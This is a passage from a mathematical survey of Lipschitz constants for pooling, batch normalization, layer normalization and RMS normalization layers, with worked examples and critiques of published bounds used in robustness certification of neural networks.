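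Avant and Morgansen (2021) prove the same result with matrices in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*. As long as each window's maximum comes from the same entry, max pooling multiplies the image by a matrix of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row. The columns of this matrix are orthogonal, so its spectral norm is the square root of the largest number of ones in a column. The number of ones in a column is the number of windows whose maximum comes from the corresponding entry. In their example, windows of length 3 with stride 2 turn (1, 1, 4, 2, 3, 2, 1) into (4, 4, 3). The 4 is the maximum of two windows, so the local Lipschitz constant there is $\sqrt2$.

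Along one axis, successive windows start $s$ positions apart, so at most $\lceil k/s\rceil$ of them contain a given position (the brackets mean rounding up). Over both axes this gives

$$N=\lceil k/s\rceil^2,\qquad\text{and the Lipschitz constant is}\quad \sqrt N=\lceil k/s\rceil .$$

For the common 3 by 3 kernel with stride 2, $\lceil 3/2\rceil=2$, so an entry can lie in 4 windows and the constant is 2. A 5 by 5 image has four windows, and all of them contain the central pixel. Raising that pixel from 0 to 1 in a black image changes the output from four zeros to four ones, a distance of 2.

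The formula assumes that the image is large enough for all these windows to fit. Tsuzuku and colleagues handle small images by replacing $k$ in the numerator with the smaller of $k$ and $h-k+1$, where $h$ is the side of the image after padding. A 3 by 3 kernel with stride 1 normally has $N=9$, but a 4 by 4 image has only four window positions, so the constant drops from 3 to 2. Cisse and colleagues had earlier used $N=k^2$ for every stride. The resulting bound is valid but can be loose. For non-overlapping 2 by 2 windows, it gives a constant of 2 instead of 1.

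### Where the correction is missing

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) treats max pooling as a map with constant 1, without any condition on the windows. This is correct when the Jacobian selects each entry at most once. But the paper applies it to AlexNet, whose 3 by 3 windows move by 2 and therefore overlap. The Jacobian can then select the same entry four times, as in the 5 by 5 image above, so the constant is 2. AlexNet has three of these pooling layers, which makes the product of the layer bounds 8 times too small. A certified radius computed from that product would be 8 times larger than the correct bound justifies.

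Avant and Morgansen remark that other authors sometimes overlook this effect, but *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) states the condition. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) gives the general bound, $N^{1/p}$ when the $p$-norm is used for both input and output, and mentions 5 and 9 as typical values of $N$. For AlexNet's windows $N$ is 4, so those values would give a valid but looser bound.

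The correction appears in one layer of a recent object detector, *LipSSD* (2026). Lébé, Prudent and colleagues gave the convolutions and activations on the path to the class scores a constant of at most 1. They also replaced max pooling with $\ell_2$-norm pooling, which outputs the Euclidean length of each window. Both kinds of pooling keep the length of a gradient unchanged during backpropagation if the windows are separate, but max pooling passes the whole gradient to one entry, while $\ell_2$-norm pooling spreads it over the window. One layer has a 3 by 3 kernel with stride 1, so they left it as max pooling and assigned it the constant 3. Replacing it would not have lowered the bound, because $\ell_2$-norm pooling with these windows also has constant 3, as an input with a single nonzero pixel shows. Lébé and colleagues point out that the factor only rescales the bound. They test the detector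 against attacks and don't certify it, so none of their robustness results depend on the 3, but it would make the radius of a certificate that passed through this layer three times smaller.

### Average pooling

The mean of a $k$ by $k$ window is the inner product of its contents with a vector whose $k^2$ entries all equal $1/k^2$. That vector has length

$$\sqrt{k^2\cdot\frac1{k^4}}=\frac1k ,$$

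so the mean changes by at most $1/k$ times the change of the window, with equality when every entry changes by the same amount. For separate windows the whole layer has Lipschitz constant $1/k$. A 2 by 2 layer halves distances at least, and a final layer that averages a whole 7 by 7 image has constant 1/7. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees* lists 1 for this case, which is a correct bound but $k$ times too large. In a network with two 2 by 2 layers it would make the product four times larger than necessary.

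With overlap, the counting argument from max pooling gives the bound $\sqrt N/k=\lceil k/s\rceil/k$.

| Kernel and stride | Windows per entry | Max pooling, constant | Average pooling, bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2, stride 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 by 3, stride 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 by 3, stride 2 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 by 3, stride 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The bound for average pooling is not always exact. For the 3 by 3 kernel with stride 2, the pooling matrix $A$ along one axis has three entries of 1/3 in each row, and neighbouring rows share one position. So $AA^\top$ has 3/9 on the diagonal and 1/9 beside it, and its eigenvalues stay below 5/9. Pooling in two dimensions applies $A$ along both axes, so its norm is $\|A\|_2^2<5/9\approx0.56$, compared with the bound of 0.67. If the stride $s$ divides the kernel size, the bound equals $1/s$, and pooling scales the norm of a uniform change by a factor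 that approaches this bound as the image grows.

### Merging average pooling with a convolution

Average pooling is linear, so if a convolution comes directly before it, the two form a single linear map. Multiplying their separate constants can overstate the constant of that map, because the pattern that the convolution amplifies most may be one that pooling averages away. Consider the filter

$$z_{i,j}=x_{i,j}-x_{i-1,j}-x_{i,j-1}+x_{i-1,j-1}.$$

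It turns a checkerboard of $+1$ and $-1$ into values of $+4$ and $-4$, so its constant on a large image is close to 4. Separate 2 by 2 average pooling has constant 1/2, and the product is 2. But in the sum of $z$ over a 2 by 2 block most terms cancel, which leaves

$$\tfrac14\,(x_{2,2}-x_{0,2}-x_{2,0}+x_{0,0})$$

for the first block. The merged map is the same filter applied to every second pixel and divided by 4, so its constant is at most 1. Power iteration finds such a constant directly if one runs it on the two layers as one function, as Tsuzuku and colleagues do for convolution and batch normalization.

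The order of the layers matters. Suppose pooling comes first, with matrix $P$ and separate windows, and a convolution $C$ follows. The rows of $P$ are orthogonal and have length $1/k$, so $PP^\top=I/k^2$ and

$$\|CP\|_2=\|C\|_2/k .$$

When average pooling with non-overlapping windows is followed by a convolution, the product of their Lipschitz constants is already exact, so merging the two layers into one linear map does not tighten the bound. In the usual sequence of convolution, ReLU, pooling and next convolution, the ReLU also prevents merging the pooling with the convolution before it. Merging therefore mainly helps networks that pool before the activation or use overlapping windows.

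### The same layers in the maximum norm

Both kinds of pooling have constant 1 if we measure changes by their largest entry instead of their Euclidean length. For max pooling, the proof for one window shows that no output changes by more than the largest change of an input. Overlapping windows don't increase the constant, because if several outputs change by 1, the largest change is still 1. This agrees with the rule $N^{1/p}$, which tends to 1 as $p$ grows. For average pooling, the mean of the changes cannot exceed the largest of them, and the two are equal when every input changes by the same amount.

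*Convergence of Deep Neural Networks with General Activation Functions and Pooling* (2022) relies on these facts to extend a convergence theorem to networks with pooling. It uses the maximum norm for max pooling and allows any $p$-norm for average pooling.

The norm that gives the smaller factor depends on the layer. AlexNet's max pooling has a factor of 1 in the maximum norm and 2 in the Euclidean norm, while non-overlapping 2 by 2 average pooling has a factor of 1 in the maximum norm and 1/2 in the Euclidean norm. The factors for the other layers have to use the same norm.

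### Pooling in semidefinite bounds

Semidefinite methods can give tighter bounds than a product of layer constants. They replace the squared length of a change $\Delta$ with a weighted version $\Delta^\top X\Delta$, where the matrix $X$ can differ from layer to layer. Suppose the weights are $\gamma^2I$ at the input and $I$ at the output, and no layer increases the weighted size of any change. Then the squared output change is at most $\gamma^2$ times the squared input change, so $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound for the network. A semidefinite program, which optimizes over matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues, searches for the weights that give the smallest $\gamma$. If every $X$ is a multiple of the identity, the result is the product of layer constants, but other choices can account for the directions each layer stretches.

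LipSDP, a 2019 method of this kind, covered fully connected networks. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2022) added conditions for pooling layers, called incremental quadratic constraints. If a pooling layer has Lipschitz constant $\mu$ and its output is weighted by $X$, it is sufficient to weight its input by $\mu^2X$. For average pooling, $X$ may couple the channels in any way, because the layer applies the same linear map to each channel. For max pooling, $X$ must be diagonal, with a separate weight for each channel.

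An example with two channels and a window with two positions shows why. Let $X$ measure only the sum of the channels. At the first position, raise channel 1 by 1 and lower channel 2 by 1, so that the weighted change of the input is zero. Suppose channel 1 has its maximum at this position and channel 2 has its maximum at the other one. The output of channel 1 then rises by 1 and that of channel 2 stays the same, so the weighted change of the output is 1, which exceeds that of the input. Average pooling would change the two outputs by $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, which still sum to zero. As Pauli and colleagues note, the diagonal restriction means the program loses the worst-case direction at each max-pooling layer.

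The 2022 method handles one-dimensional signals and windows with stride equal to kernel size. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, extended it to images, residual layers and other components. The user must supply the pooling constant $\mu$, which is $\sqrt N$ for overlapping max pooling. Using 1 instead would make the bound invalid, as it does in a simple product.

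Pauli and colleagues tested GLipSDP on two versions of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, one with average pooling and one with max pooling. LipSDP has no constraint for pooling, so to use it they had to cut the network at every pooling layer and multiply the bounds of the pieces. GLipSDP bounded the whole network with one program and gave a smaller bound in both cases. However, a notebook with 32 GB of memory was not enough for GLipSDP to handle either a seven-layer or an eight-layer network whole, so they had to split those as well.

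*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) avoids semidefinite programs and rewrites the maximum of two numbers as

$$\max(a,b)=\tfrac12(a+b)+\tfrac12|a-b| .$$

Max pooling over a larger window then becomes a series of such steps along the rows and columns. Each step consists of fixed matrices and a diagonal matrix of signs, so one can combine the fixed matrices with a neighbouring convolution before taking norms. For a single pair, adding the Euclidean norms of the two terms gives $\sqrt2$, although the true constant is 1. The rewriting therefore improves the bound only when the cancellation with neighbouring matrices outweighs this loss.

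Avant and Morgansen instead tighten the bound around one image. If every ReLU output in a pooling window stays at zero throughout a ball around that image, the pooled output is zero there too, and they can drop the corresponding column from the next layer's matrix. They find these pooled outputs by passing a mask of zeros and ones through the max-pooling layer. The pooling layer still contributes its full factor $\sqrt N$, but the smaller matrices around it helped make the certified radii for AlexNet and VGG-16, a deeper image classifier, orders of magnitude larger than those from the global product.

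## Batch normalization in inference and in training

Most convolutional classifiers also contain batch normalization layers, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015 to speed up training. Such a layer treats each channel separately. For channel $i$ it computes

$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sqrt{v_i+\epsilon}}+\beta_i ,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $v_i$ are a mean and a variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant such as 0.00001, and $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are a trained scale and shift. In training mode, the mean and variance come from the current batch, the group of examples that the network processes together. The program also keeps running averages of both, and in inference mode the layer uses these stored numbers instead.

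The two modes share a formula, but they are different functions with different Lipschitz constants. (Layer normalization and RMS normalization, which transformers use, compute their statistics within each token and have only one mode.)

### The constant in inference mode

With stored statistics, the layer multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another fixed number. The linear part is a diagonal matrix, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest entry in absolute value:

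$$\max_i\frac{|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt{v_i+\epsilon}} .$$

A change in the channel with the largest scale attains the Lipschitz bound. Gouk and colleagues point out that the constant stays the same if we measure vectors by their largest absolute entry or by the sum of their entries' absolute values.

A channel that hardly varied during training gets a large scale. With variance 0.0001, $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.00001$, the scale is $1/\sqrt{0.00011}\approx95$. One such channel gives the whole layer a Lipschitz constant of 95, even if the other channels all have scale 1. Gouk and colleagues leave $\epsilon$ out of their formula, which would give 100 here. For a channel with zero variance, the formula gives 316 with $\epsilon$ and infinity without it.

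*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks diverged or failed to train at all when each batch normalization layer was divided by its Lipschitz constant, so training seems to need the scale. The paper's method therefore caps the constant at a value $c$, which the network learns separately for each layer under a penalty. If the layer's constant $K$ exceeds $c$, the method multiplies the whole layer by $c/K$. The paper describes this as equivalent to raising small standard deviations to $1/c$, but the two differ. For standard deviations of 0.01 and 1 and a cap of 10, multiplying by $c/K$ gives scales of 10 and 0.1, while raising the small standard deviation gives 10 and 1. Both satisfy the cap, but only the second leaves the channel with standard deviation 1 unchanged.

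### Merging with the layer before it

Suppose two channels with variance 1 pass through $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$ and then through batch normalization with $\gamma=1$. The second channel now has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the normalization scales are 1 and 100 (ignoring $\epsilon$). The product of the two layer constants is $1\times100=100$. But the merged map is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

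which has constant 1.

Trained networks are prone to this kind of overestimate because the standard deviation that the layer divides by depends on the weights just before it. The size of a row of $W$ therefore has almost no effect on the merged map. If we multiply one row by 10, that channel's standard deviation also grows tenfold, and the two changes cancel once the running averages catch up. If the inputs of $W$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, each merged row has length $|\gamma_i|$. For 64 channels with $\gamma=1$, the merged constant lies between 1, when the rows are perpendicular, and 8, when they are all parallel.

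Tsuzuku and colleagues note that the same cancellation makes training methods that penalize only the norms of the weights ineffective. They instead bound each convolution jointly with the normalization after it. With margin training, they certified a median radius of more than 0.029 for a 16-layer residual network on photographs of house numbers. The network's accuracy on unperturbed images was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% with weight decay. They could not obtain radii of this size for the same network with weight decay or with two methods that constrain only the weights. However, margin training also enlarges the margins, so the treatment of normalization explains only part of the difference.

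Gouk and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constants of the convolution and the normalization separately, and shrink $\gamma$ when the normalization's constant is too large. On CIFAR-100, a 19-layer network without skip paths reached 56.1% accuracy. Limiting the constants in the Euclidean norm raised this to 57.5%, batch normalization alone to 64.2%, and both together to 70.2%. These accuracies are not certified, but they show that limiting $\gamma$ need not prevent training.

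Normalization can be merged with a linear layer only if it directly follows that layer. A common residual branch applies the sequence normalization, ReLU, convolution twice. The second normalization merges with the first convolution, but the first normalization follows the previous block's addition, so it needs its own factor in the Lipschitz bound.

Power iteration can fail on a normalization layer by itself. Programs often run one step per training update and reuse the vector, which settles on a single channel and stays there even if another channel later gets the largest scale. Tsuzuku and colleagues add a small perturbation at each step to prevent this. For a single layer, one can also read off the largest scale directly.

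### Training mode as a map between batches

In training mode, changing one example changes the outputs of the others. For a channel with the values 1, 2 and 3 in a batch of three examples, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the outputs are about $-1.22$, 0 and 1.22. If the third value becomes 30, the outputs become $-0.74$, $-0.67$ and 1.41. The layer therefore has no Lipschitz constant as a function of a single example. We have to treat it as a map from batches to batches, and measure a batch by its Frobenius norm.

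To find the constant, take one channel and a batch of $B$ examples. Subtracting the mean is an orthogonal projection, so it never increases a distance. Let $z$ be the resulting vector of $B$ values. The layer divides it by $s=\sqrt{\|z\|^2/B+\epsilon}$, and the Jacobian of $z/s$ is

$$\frac1s\Big(I-\frac{zz^\top}{Bs^2}\Big).$$

The Jacobian of $z\mapsto z/s$ multiplies directions perpendicular to $z$ by $1/s$ and the direction of $z$ by $\epsilon/s^3$. Since $s\ge\sqrt\epsilon$, neither factor exceeds $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. Both factors equal this bound when the channel has the same value for every example in the batch, because then $z=0$. Channels do not interact, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\epsilon$.

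*An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* gives the bound $2/\sqrt\epsilon$ for $\gamma=1$. Its proof adds the norms of the two terms in the Jacobian, although the second term is subtracted from the first. This gives about $1.09/\sqrt\epsilon$, which the proof rounds up to $2/\sqrt\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.00001$, the exact constant is 316 and the published bound is 632.

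The large constant comes from channels that are nearly constant across the batch. If two examples both have the value 0 and we move them to 0.001 and $-0.001$, their outputs move from 0 to about 0.30 and $-0.30$, 300 times as far. A channel with variance 1 has a local constant of only about 1. But a global bound must hold for the worst batch, so the product of the constants for 20 normalization layers is about $10^{50}$.

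Tsuzuku and colleagues also use the inference formula during training. The formula does not give a valid bound for the function the network computes in training mode, but they found that it works as a penalty. They compute the certificates afterwards, in inference mode.

### Exponential growth with depth

The figure of $10^{50}$ is only an upper bound, but the Lipschitz constant can actually grow exponentially when batch normalization is in training mode. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove this for a deliberately simple network in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*. The batch is a $d \times d$ matrix $X$ with one row per example and one column per channel. Each of $M$ layers multiplies $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $W$, which preserves all distances, and then divides every column by its length. The network has no activation function, mean subtraction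 or $\epsilon$.

Their theorem states that for every width $d\ge2$ there are positive constants $C$ and $c$ such that, for every depth $M$, some choice of orthogonal weights gives the network a Lipschitz constant of at least $Ce^{cM}$. The outputs have Frobenius norm $\sqrt d$, so no two can be more than $2\sqrt d$ apart. The growth must therefore come from pairs of input batches whose distance is exponentially small in $M$.

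The proof constructs such a pair.

1. Call a normalized batch isotropic if its columns are perpendicular, and measure isotropy by $I(X)=\det(X^\top X)^{1/d}$. This is 1 for perpendicular columns and 0 for a rank-deficient batch, whose columns are linearly dependent.
2. By a result of Meterez and colleagues from 2024, a random orthogonal matrix followed by normalization raises the isotropy on average. While $I$ stays below a fixed level under 1, the average gain is at least a fixed factor $r>1$. Some particular matrix does at least as well as the average, so one can pick a good $W$ for each layer in turn.
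3. Start with a batch $X_0$ whose columns are nearly parallel, with inner products $1-t$. Its smallest singular value is $\sqrt t$. Choose $t$ exponentially small in $M$, but just large enough that $M$ layers make the batch nearly isotropic.
4. Let $Y_0$ be the same batch with its smallest singular value set to zero. It lies at a distance of only $\sqrt t$ from $X_0$.
5. Multiplying by $W$ and rescaling columns cannot increase the rank, so $Y_M$ is still rank-deficient. Some unit vector $u$ satisfies $Y_Mu=0$, while $X_Mu$ has at least the length of the smallest singular value of $X_M$, which is now bounded away from zero. The two outputs are therefore at least a fixed distance apart.

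Dividing this fixed distance by $\sqrt t$ gives the exponential bound.

Leaving out $\epsilon$ makes the theorem look less impressive at first. Without it, a single normalization layer already has no finite constant over all batches, since two tiny columns that point in opposite directions become unit vectors a distance of 2 apart. Exponential growth is interesting only if it also occurs when no column is close to zero. A small example shows that it does. Use the same rotation at every layer:

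$$W=\frac1{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If both columns equal the same unit vector $u$, multiplying by $W$ gives $3u/\sqrt5$ and $u/\sqrt5$, and normalization turns both back into $u$. If we add tiny changes $p$ and $q$, both perpendicular to $u$, to the two columns, one layer turns these changes into $(2p+q)/3$ and $2q-p$, up to much smaller terms. Their difference grows from $q-p$ to $\tfrac53(q-p)$. The layers only divide by lengths of about 1.34 and 0.45, but over 20 layers the difference grows by a factor of $(5/3)^{20}\approx27{,}000$, and a small $\epsilon$ hardly changes this factor.

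The proof guarantees only a much slower rate. For width two, its constants give at most about $0.71\times1.067^M$, or 18 at 50 layers. The Lipschitz constant certainly grows exponentially for suitable weights, but the theorem alone does not show that it is large at ordinary depths.

Soleymani and colleagues also remove two of the simplifications. If the batch has at least $d+1$ examples, one can embed the construction in batches whose columns have mean zero, where subtracting the mean changes nothing. For ReLU, they set the shift $\beta$ to 2. Normalized entries lie between $-1$ and 1, so the shifted values are all positive and ReLU leaves them unchanged. The next layer's mean subtraction then removes the shift. They also add a linear classifier that separates the two outputs. Its margin stays above a fixed value at every depth, but an exponentially small change to the batch flips its decision,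 so the large constant reflects a real weakness in this network rather than a loose bound.

### The experiments

Soleymani and colleagues first tested the construction at width two, using a grid search to choose the rotation at each layer. As depth increased, the ratio of output distance to input distance grew exponentially for the constructed pair, but its median and 95th percentile stayed nearly flat for random Gaussian changes. The instability therefore depends on a special starting point. This is consistent with an earlier result by Meterez and colleagues that linear networks avoid the explosion when the batch satisfies suitable full-rank conditions.

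Photographs and drawings are close to low-rank matrices, so noise that adds new singular directions should do more damage than noise of the same size that only changes the existing singular values. The next experiments tested this prediction on a pretrained 56-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and on small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same 28 by 28 format. They used four types of noise: independent noise in every pixel, one random offset per row, one random offset per column, and changes to the singular values only. For the 28 by 28 images, each noise matrix had Frobenius norm $28\sigma$ before clipping to valid pixel values, where $\sigma$ is the noise level.

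On all three datasets, accuracy, confidence and margin held up longest under singular-value noise. Soleymani and colleagues present these results as curves, without accuracy figures in the text. They also compared the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks with versions that had no batch normalization. With batch normalization, accuracy often stayed high at low noise and then dropped sharply. Without it, accuracy typically declined more gradually.

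These results are weak evidence for the mechanism in the theorem. The theorem concerns the rank of a batch, with examples as rows and channels as columns, but the experiments change the rank of a single image, with rows and columns of pixels. Row and column offsets are also a problem for the rank explanation because they did more damage than singular-value noise, even though they add a matrix of rank one and often preserve or lower the image's measured rank. Soleymani and colleagues also do not state whether the layers used batch statistics or stored ones. People normally evaluate a pretrained classifier in inference mode, but the theorem is about training mode.

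### Normalization as capacity control

A year earlier, *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) argued almost the reverse. It claimed that normalization reduces a network's Lipschitz constant exponentially in the number of layers, and that this helps explain why normalized networks train faster and generalize better.

The idea builds on *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), which compares two networks that differ in one normalization layer. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a channel's values in the network without the layer, $\hat g$ the corresponding gradient with it, $\sigma$ the channel's standard deviation and $\hat y$ its normalized values. Then

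$$\|\hat g\|^2\le\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\Big(\|g\|^2-\tfrac1B\langle\mathbf 1,g\rangle^2-\tfrac1B\langle\hat y,g\rangle^2\Big).$$

The two subtracted terms correspond to the directions that the training-mode Jacobian removes, namely a common shift of all examples and a rescaling of the channel. Because of the factor in front, the layer shrinks the gradient if $\sigma$ is larger than $\gamma$, but the bound allows the gradient to grow if $\sigma$ is much smaller than $\gamma$.

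Than extends this to many layers, but without $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and with fixed means and variances, as in inference mode. The Lipschitz constant of a normalized network is at most the product of the weight norms times the product of the normalization constants. For unnormalized ReLU networks with weight norms up to $s_1,\dots,s_M$, some choice of weights gives a Lipschitz constant equal to the product $s_1s_2\cdots s_M$. If all variances are large, the normalization constants are below 1, and the bound for normalized networks is exponentially smaller than the worst unnormalized case.

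Both results are correct, but they compare an upper bound for one family with the worst member of another. They don't show that adding normalization to a given network makes it less sensitive. For example, a network of $M$ linear layers has constant $2^M$ if every weight matrix is $2I$, and $2^{-M}$ if every weight matrix is $\tfrac12I$. If the data has variance 1 in each channel, normalization cancels the scale of the weights, so it lowers the first constant to 1 and raises the second to 1.

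To show that large variances occur in practice, Than trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The product of $1/\sigma$ over its 20 normalization layers was about $10^{-25}$, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation of 18. However, Than puts the product of the weight norms for this architecture at about $10^{50}$, so multiplying the two still gives about $10^{25}$. The factor of $10^{-25}$ also appears to be calculated from one variance per layer, while the Lipschitz constant depends on the channel with the smallest variance. The trained scales, which Than names as a limitation, can undo part of this reduction too.

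Than's formula for a single layer also contains an error. It gives the Lipschitz constant as the Euclidean length of the vector of all scales instead of the largest scale. For 256 channels with scale 1, this gives 16 instead of 1, which is a valid upper bound but not the constant.

The two papers do not contradict each other, as a comparison of their assumptions shows.

| | Soleymani and colleagues | Than |
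|---|---|---|
| Statistics | computed from the batch | fixed |
| Function | from batches to batches | from one input to one output |
| Weights | orthogonal, chosen for the proof | any, with bounded norms |
| Condition | a batch close to rank-deficient | large variance in every channel |
| Result for normalized networks | lower bound that grows with depth | upper bound that shrinks relative to the weight norms |

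The conditions are incompatible. An orthogonal matrix preserves the total variance of a batch. If all $d$ channels enter with variance 1, their variances after the multiplication still sum to $d$, so at least one is no larger than 1. Without $\epsilon$, the Lipschitz constant of the normalization is then at least 1 in every layer, and the reduction that Than describes cannot occur.

### What carries over to a deployed network

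A deployed classifier normally runs in inference mode, where batch normalization applies a fixed affine map to each example, regardless of the rest of the batch. The theorem of Soleymani and colleagues does not apply to this function, so it does not invalidate a certificate that includes the factor $|\gamma_i|/\sqrt{v_i+\epsilon}$ for each normalization layer.

Stored statistics don't rule out exponential growth, though. Return to the rotation example, and suppose that the two channels were always equal in the training data, with variance 1. The stored standard deviations are then $3/\sqrt5$ and $1/\sqrt5$, and each layer maps an input $(a,b)$ to

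$$\Big(\frac{2a+b}3,\;2b-a\Big).$$

Inputs with $a=b$ pass through unchanged, but any difference between the channels grows by a factor of $5/3$ per layer, exactly as in training mode. After 20 layers, a difference of 0.001 grows to 27. The whole chain is linear, so we can compute its Lipschitz constant directly, which gives about 61,000. Multiplying the constants of the 20 merged layers, each equal to $\sqrt5$, gives a valid bound of 9.8 million. Multiplying only the norms of the weight matrices gives 1, which is too small to be a bound.

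The size of this effect in a trained network depends on its weights and stored variances. The theorem shows that some weights cause exponential growth, but it does not show that training produces such weights. Certifying a network requires computing its merged constants, which are valid only while the stored statistics stay fixed.

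## Layer normalization and RMS normalization

Transformers normalize each token by itself. For a token $x$ with $d$ entries and mean $\mu$, layer normalization computes

$$y=\gamma\circ\frac{x-\mu\mathbf 1}{\sigma}+\beta,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained vectors and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. RMS normalization, which Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models use, skips the mean:

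$$y=\gamma\circ\frac xr,\qquad r=\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d+\epsilon}.$$

### The Jacobian

Take RMS normalization with $\gamma=1$ first. The derivative of $r$ with respect to $x$ is $x^\top/(dr)$, so the quotient rule gives

$$J=\frac1r\Big(I-\frac{xx^\top}{d\,r^2}\Big).$$

Normalization multiplies a small change perpendicular to $x$ by $1/r$. Because $\|x\|^2/d=r^2-\epsilon$, it multiplies a small change along $x$ by only $\epsilon/r^3$, so increasing the norm of an ordinary token vector hardly changes the output.

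Layer normalization first multiplies by the projection $P=I-\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top/d$, which subtracts the mean, and then applies RMS normalization to $z=Px$. By the chain rule,

$$J=\frac1\sigma\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\Big(P-\frac{zz^\top}{d\,\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This is the training-mode Jacobian of batch normalization, with the $d$ entries of one token in place of the $B$ examples in a batch. Before the multiplication by $\gamma$, it acts on three kinds of direction:

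- an equal change to every entry gives 0;
- a change along $z$ is multiplied by $\epsilon/\sigma^3$;
- a change in any of the other $d-2$ directions is multiplied by $1/\sigma$.

The local Lipschitz constant of layer normalization is therefore at most $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sigma$. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) also proves this bound. The constant is largest for tokens whose entries are nearly equal, however large those entries are, whereas RMS normalization has a large local constant only near the zero token. For a token whose entries are all 5, with $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.00001$, the local constant is 316 for layer normalization and 0.2 for RMS normalization.

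Since $\sigma$ and $r$ are never below $\sqrt\epsilon$, both layers have the global bound

$$\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt\epsilon},$$

which for $\gamma=1$ is 316 with $\epsilon=0.00001$ and 1,000 with $\epsilon=0.000001$. For RMS normalization the bound is exact, because the zero token attains it. For layer normalization the exact constant is $\|\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)P\|_2/\sqrt\epsilon$, which is smaller by a factor of at most $\sqrt{1-1/d}$. At width 4,096 the difference is about 0.01%.

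### Width two

A token with only two entries has no directions of the third kind. Write the token as $(m+t,\;m-t)$. The mean is $m$ and the variance is $t^2$, so without $\epsilon$ the output is $(1,-1)$ for every positive $t$ and $(-1,1)$ for every negative $t$. The layer's derivative is zero everywhere except at $t=0$, where the output jumps. For example, the inputs $(0.001,0)$ and $(0,0.001)$ are 0.0014 apart, but their outputs are 2.8 apart. Inputs on opposite sides of $t=0$ can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay 2.8 apart, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

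*Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives the Jacobian without $\epsilon$ and gives its spectral norm as $\sqrt d/\|z\|$. The paper's list of eigenvalues has $d-2$ non-zero entries, so this formula holds only for widths of 3 or more. At width 2 the norm is 0 wherever the Jacobian exists, so a program that only samples slopes would miss the jump in the output where the two inputs are equal.

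With $\epsilon$ under the root, the first output becomes $t/\sqrt{t^2+\epsilon}$, a steep but continuous curve. For $\epsilon=0.00001$ it looks like this:

| $t$ | First output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 316 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 274 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.01 |

The slope at the former jump is $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, which equals the global bound. Wider tokens differ in that the map does not become flat away from the steep region, because $d-2$ directions keep the slope $1/\sigma$.

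### Where epsilon goes

Some published bounds for these layers contain an extra factor of $\sqrt d$. The reason is that they put the floor on a different quantity. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*, give both kinds. If the Euclidean length of the vector entering the normalization is at least $r_{\min}$, their bound is $2\max|\gamma_i|\sqrt d/r_{\min}$. With $\epsilon$ added to the mean square, it is $2\max|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\epsilon$. The two agree once we notice that an $\epsilon$ in the mean square acts like a minimum length of $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$, so the factor $\sqrt d$ cancels. (The factor 2 is unnecessary, as in the published bound for batch normalization.)

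A program that adds $\epsilon$ to the sum of squares instead of the mean has the larger constant. Adding $\epsilon$ to the standard deviation, outside the root, makes the constant larger still. The table gives the constant for $\gamma=1$, with numerical values for $\epsilon=0.00001$ and $d=4{,}096$.

| Denominator | Constant | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\lVert z\rVert^2/d+\epsilon}$ | $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ | 316 |
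| $\sqrt{(\lVert z\rVert^2+\epsilon)/d}$ | $\sqrt{d/\epsilon}$ | 20,239 |
| $\lVert z\rVert/\sqrt d+\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon$ | 100,000 |

The three versions give practically the same output on an ordinary token with variance 1. Transformers usually use the first, but anyone computing a certificate has to check which one the code uses.

### Ordinary tokens

A token with $\sigma=1$ and $\gamma=1$ has a local constant of 1, not 316. This matters for certificates because $\sigma$ cannot change quickly. If a token moves by a distance $R$, its $\sigma$ changes by at most $R/\sqrt d$. On a ball of radius $R$ around the token, the layer therefore has the bound

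$$\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\sigma-R/\sqrt d},$$

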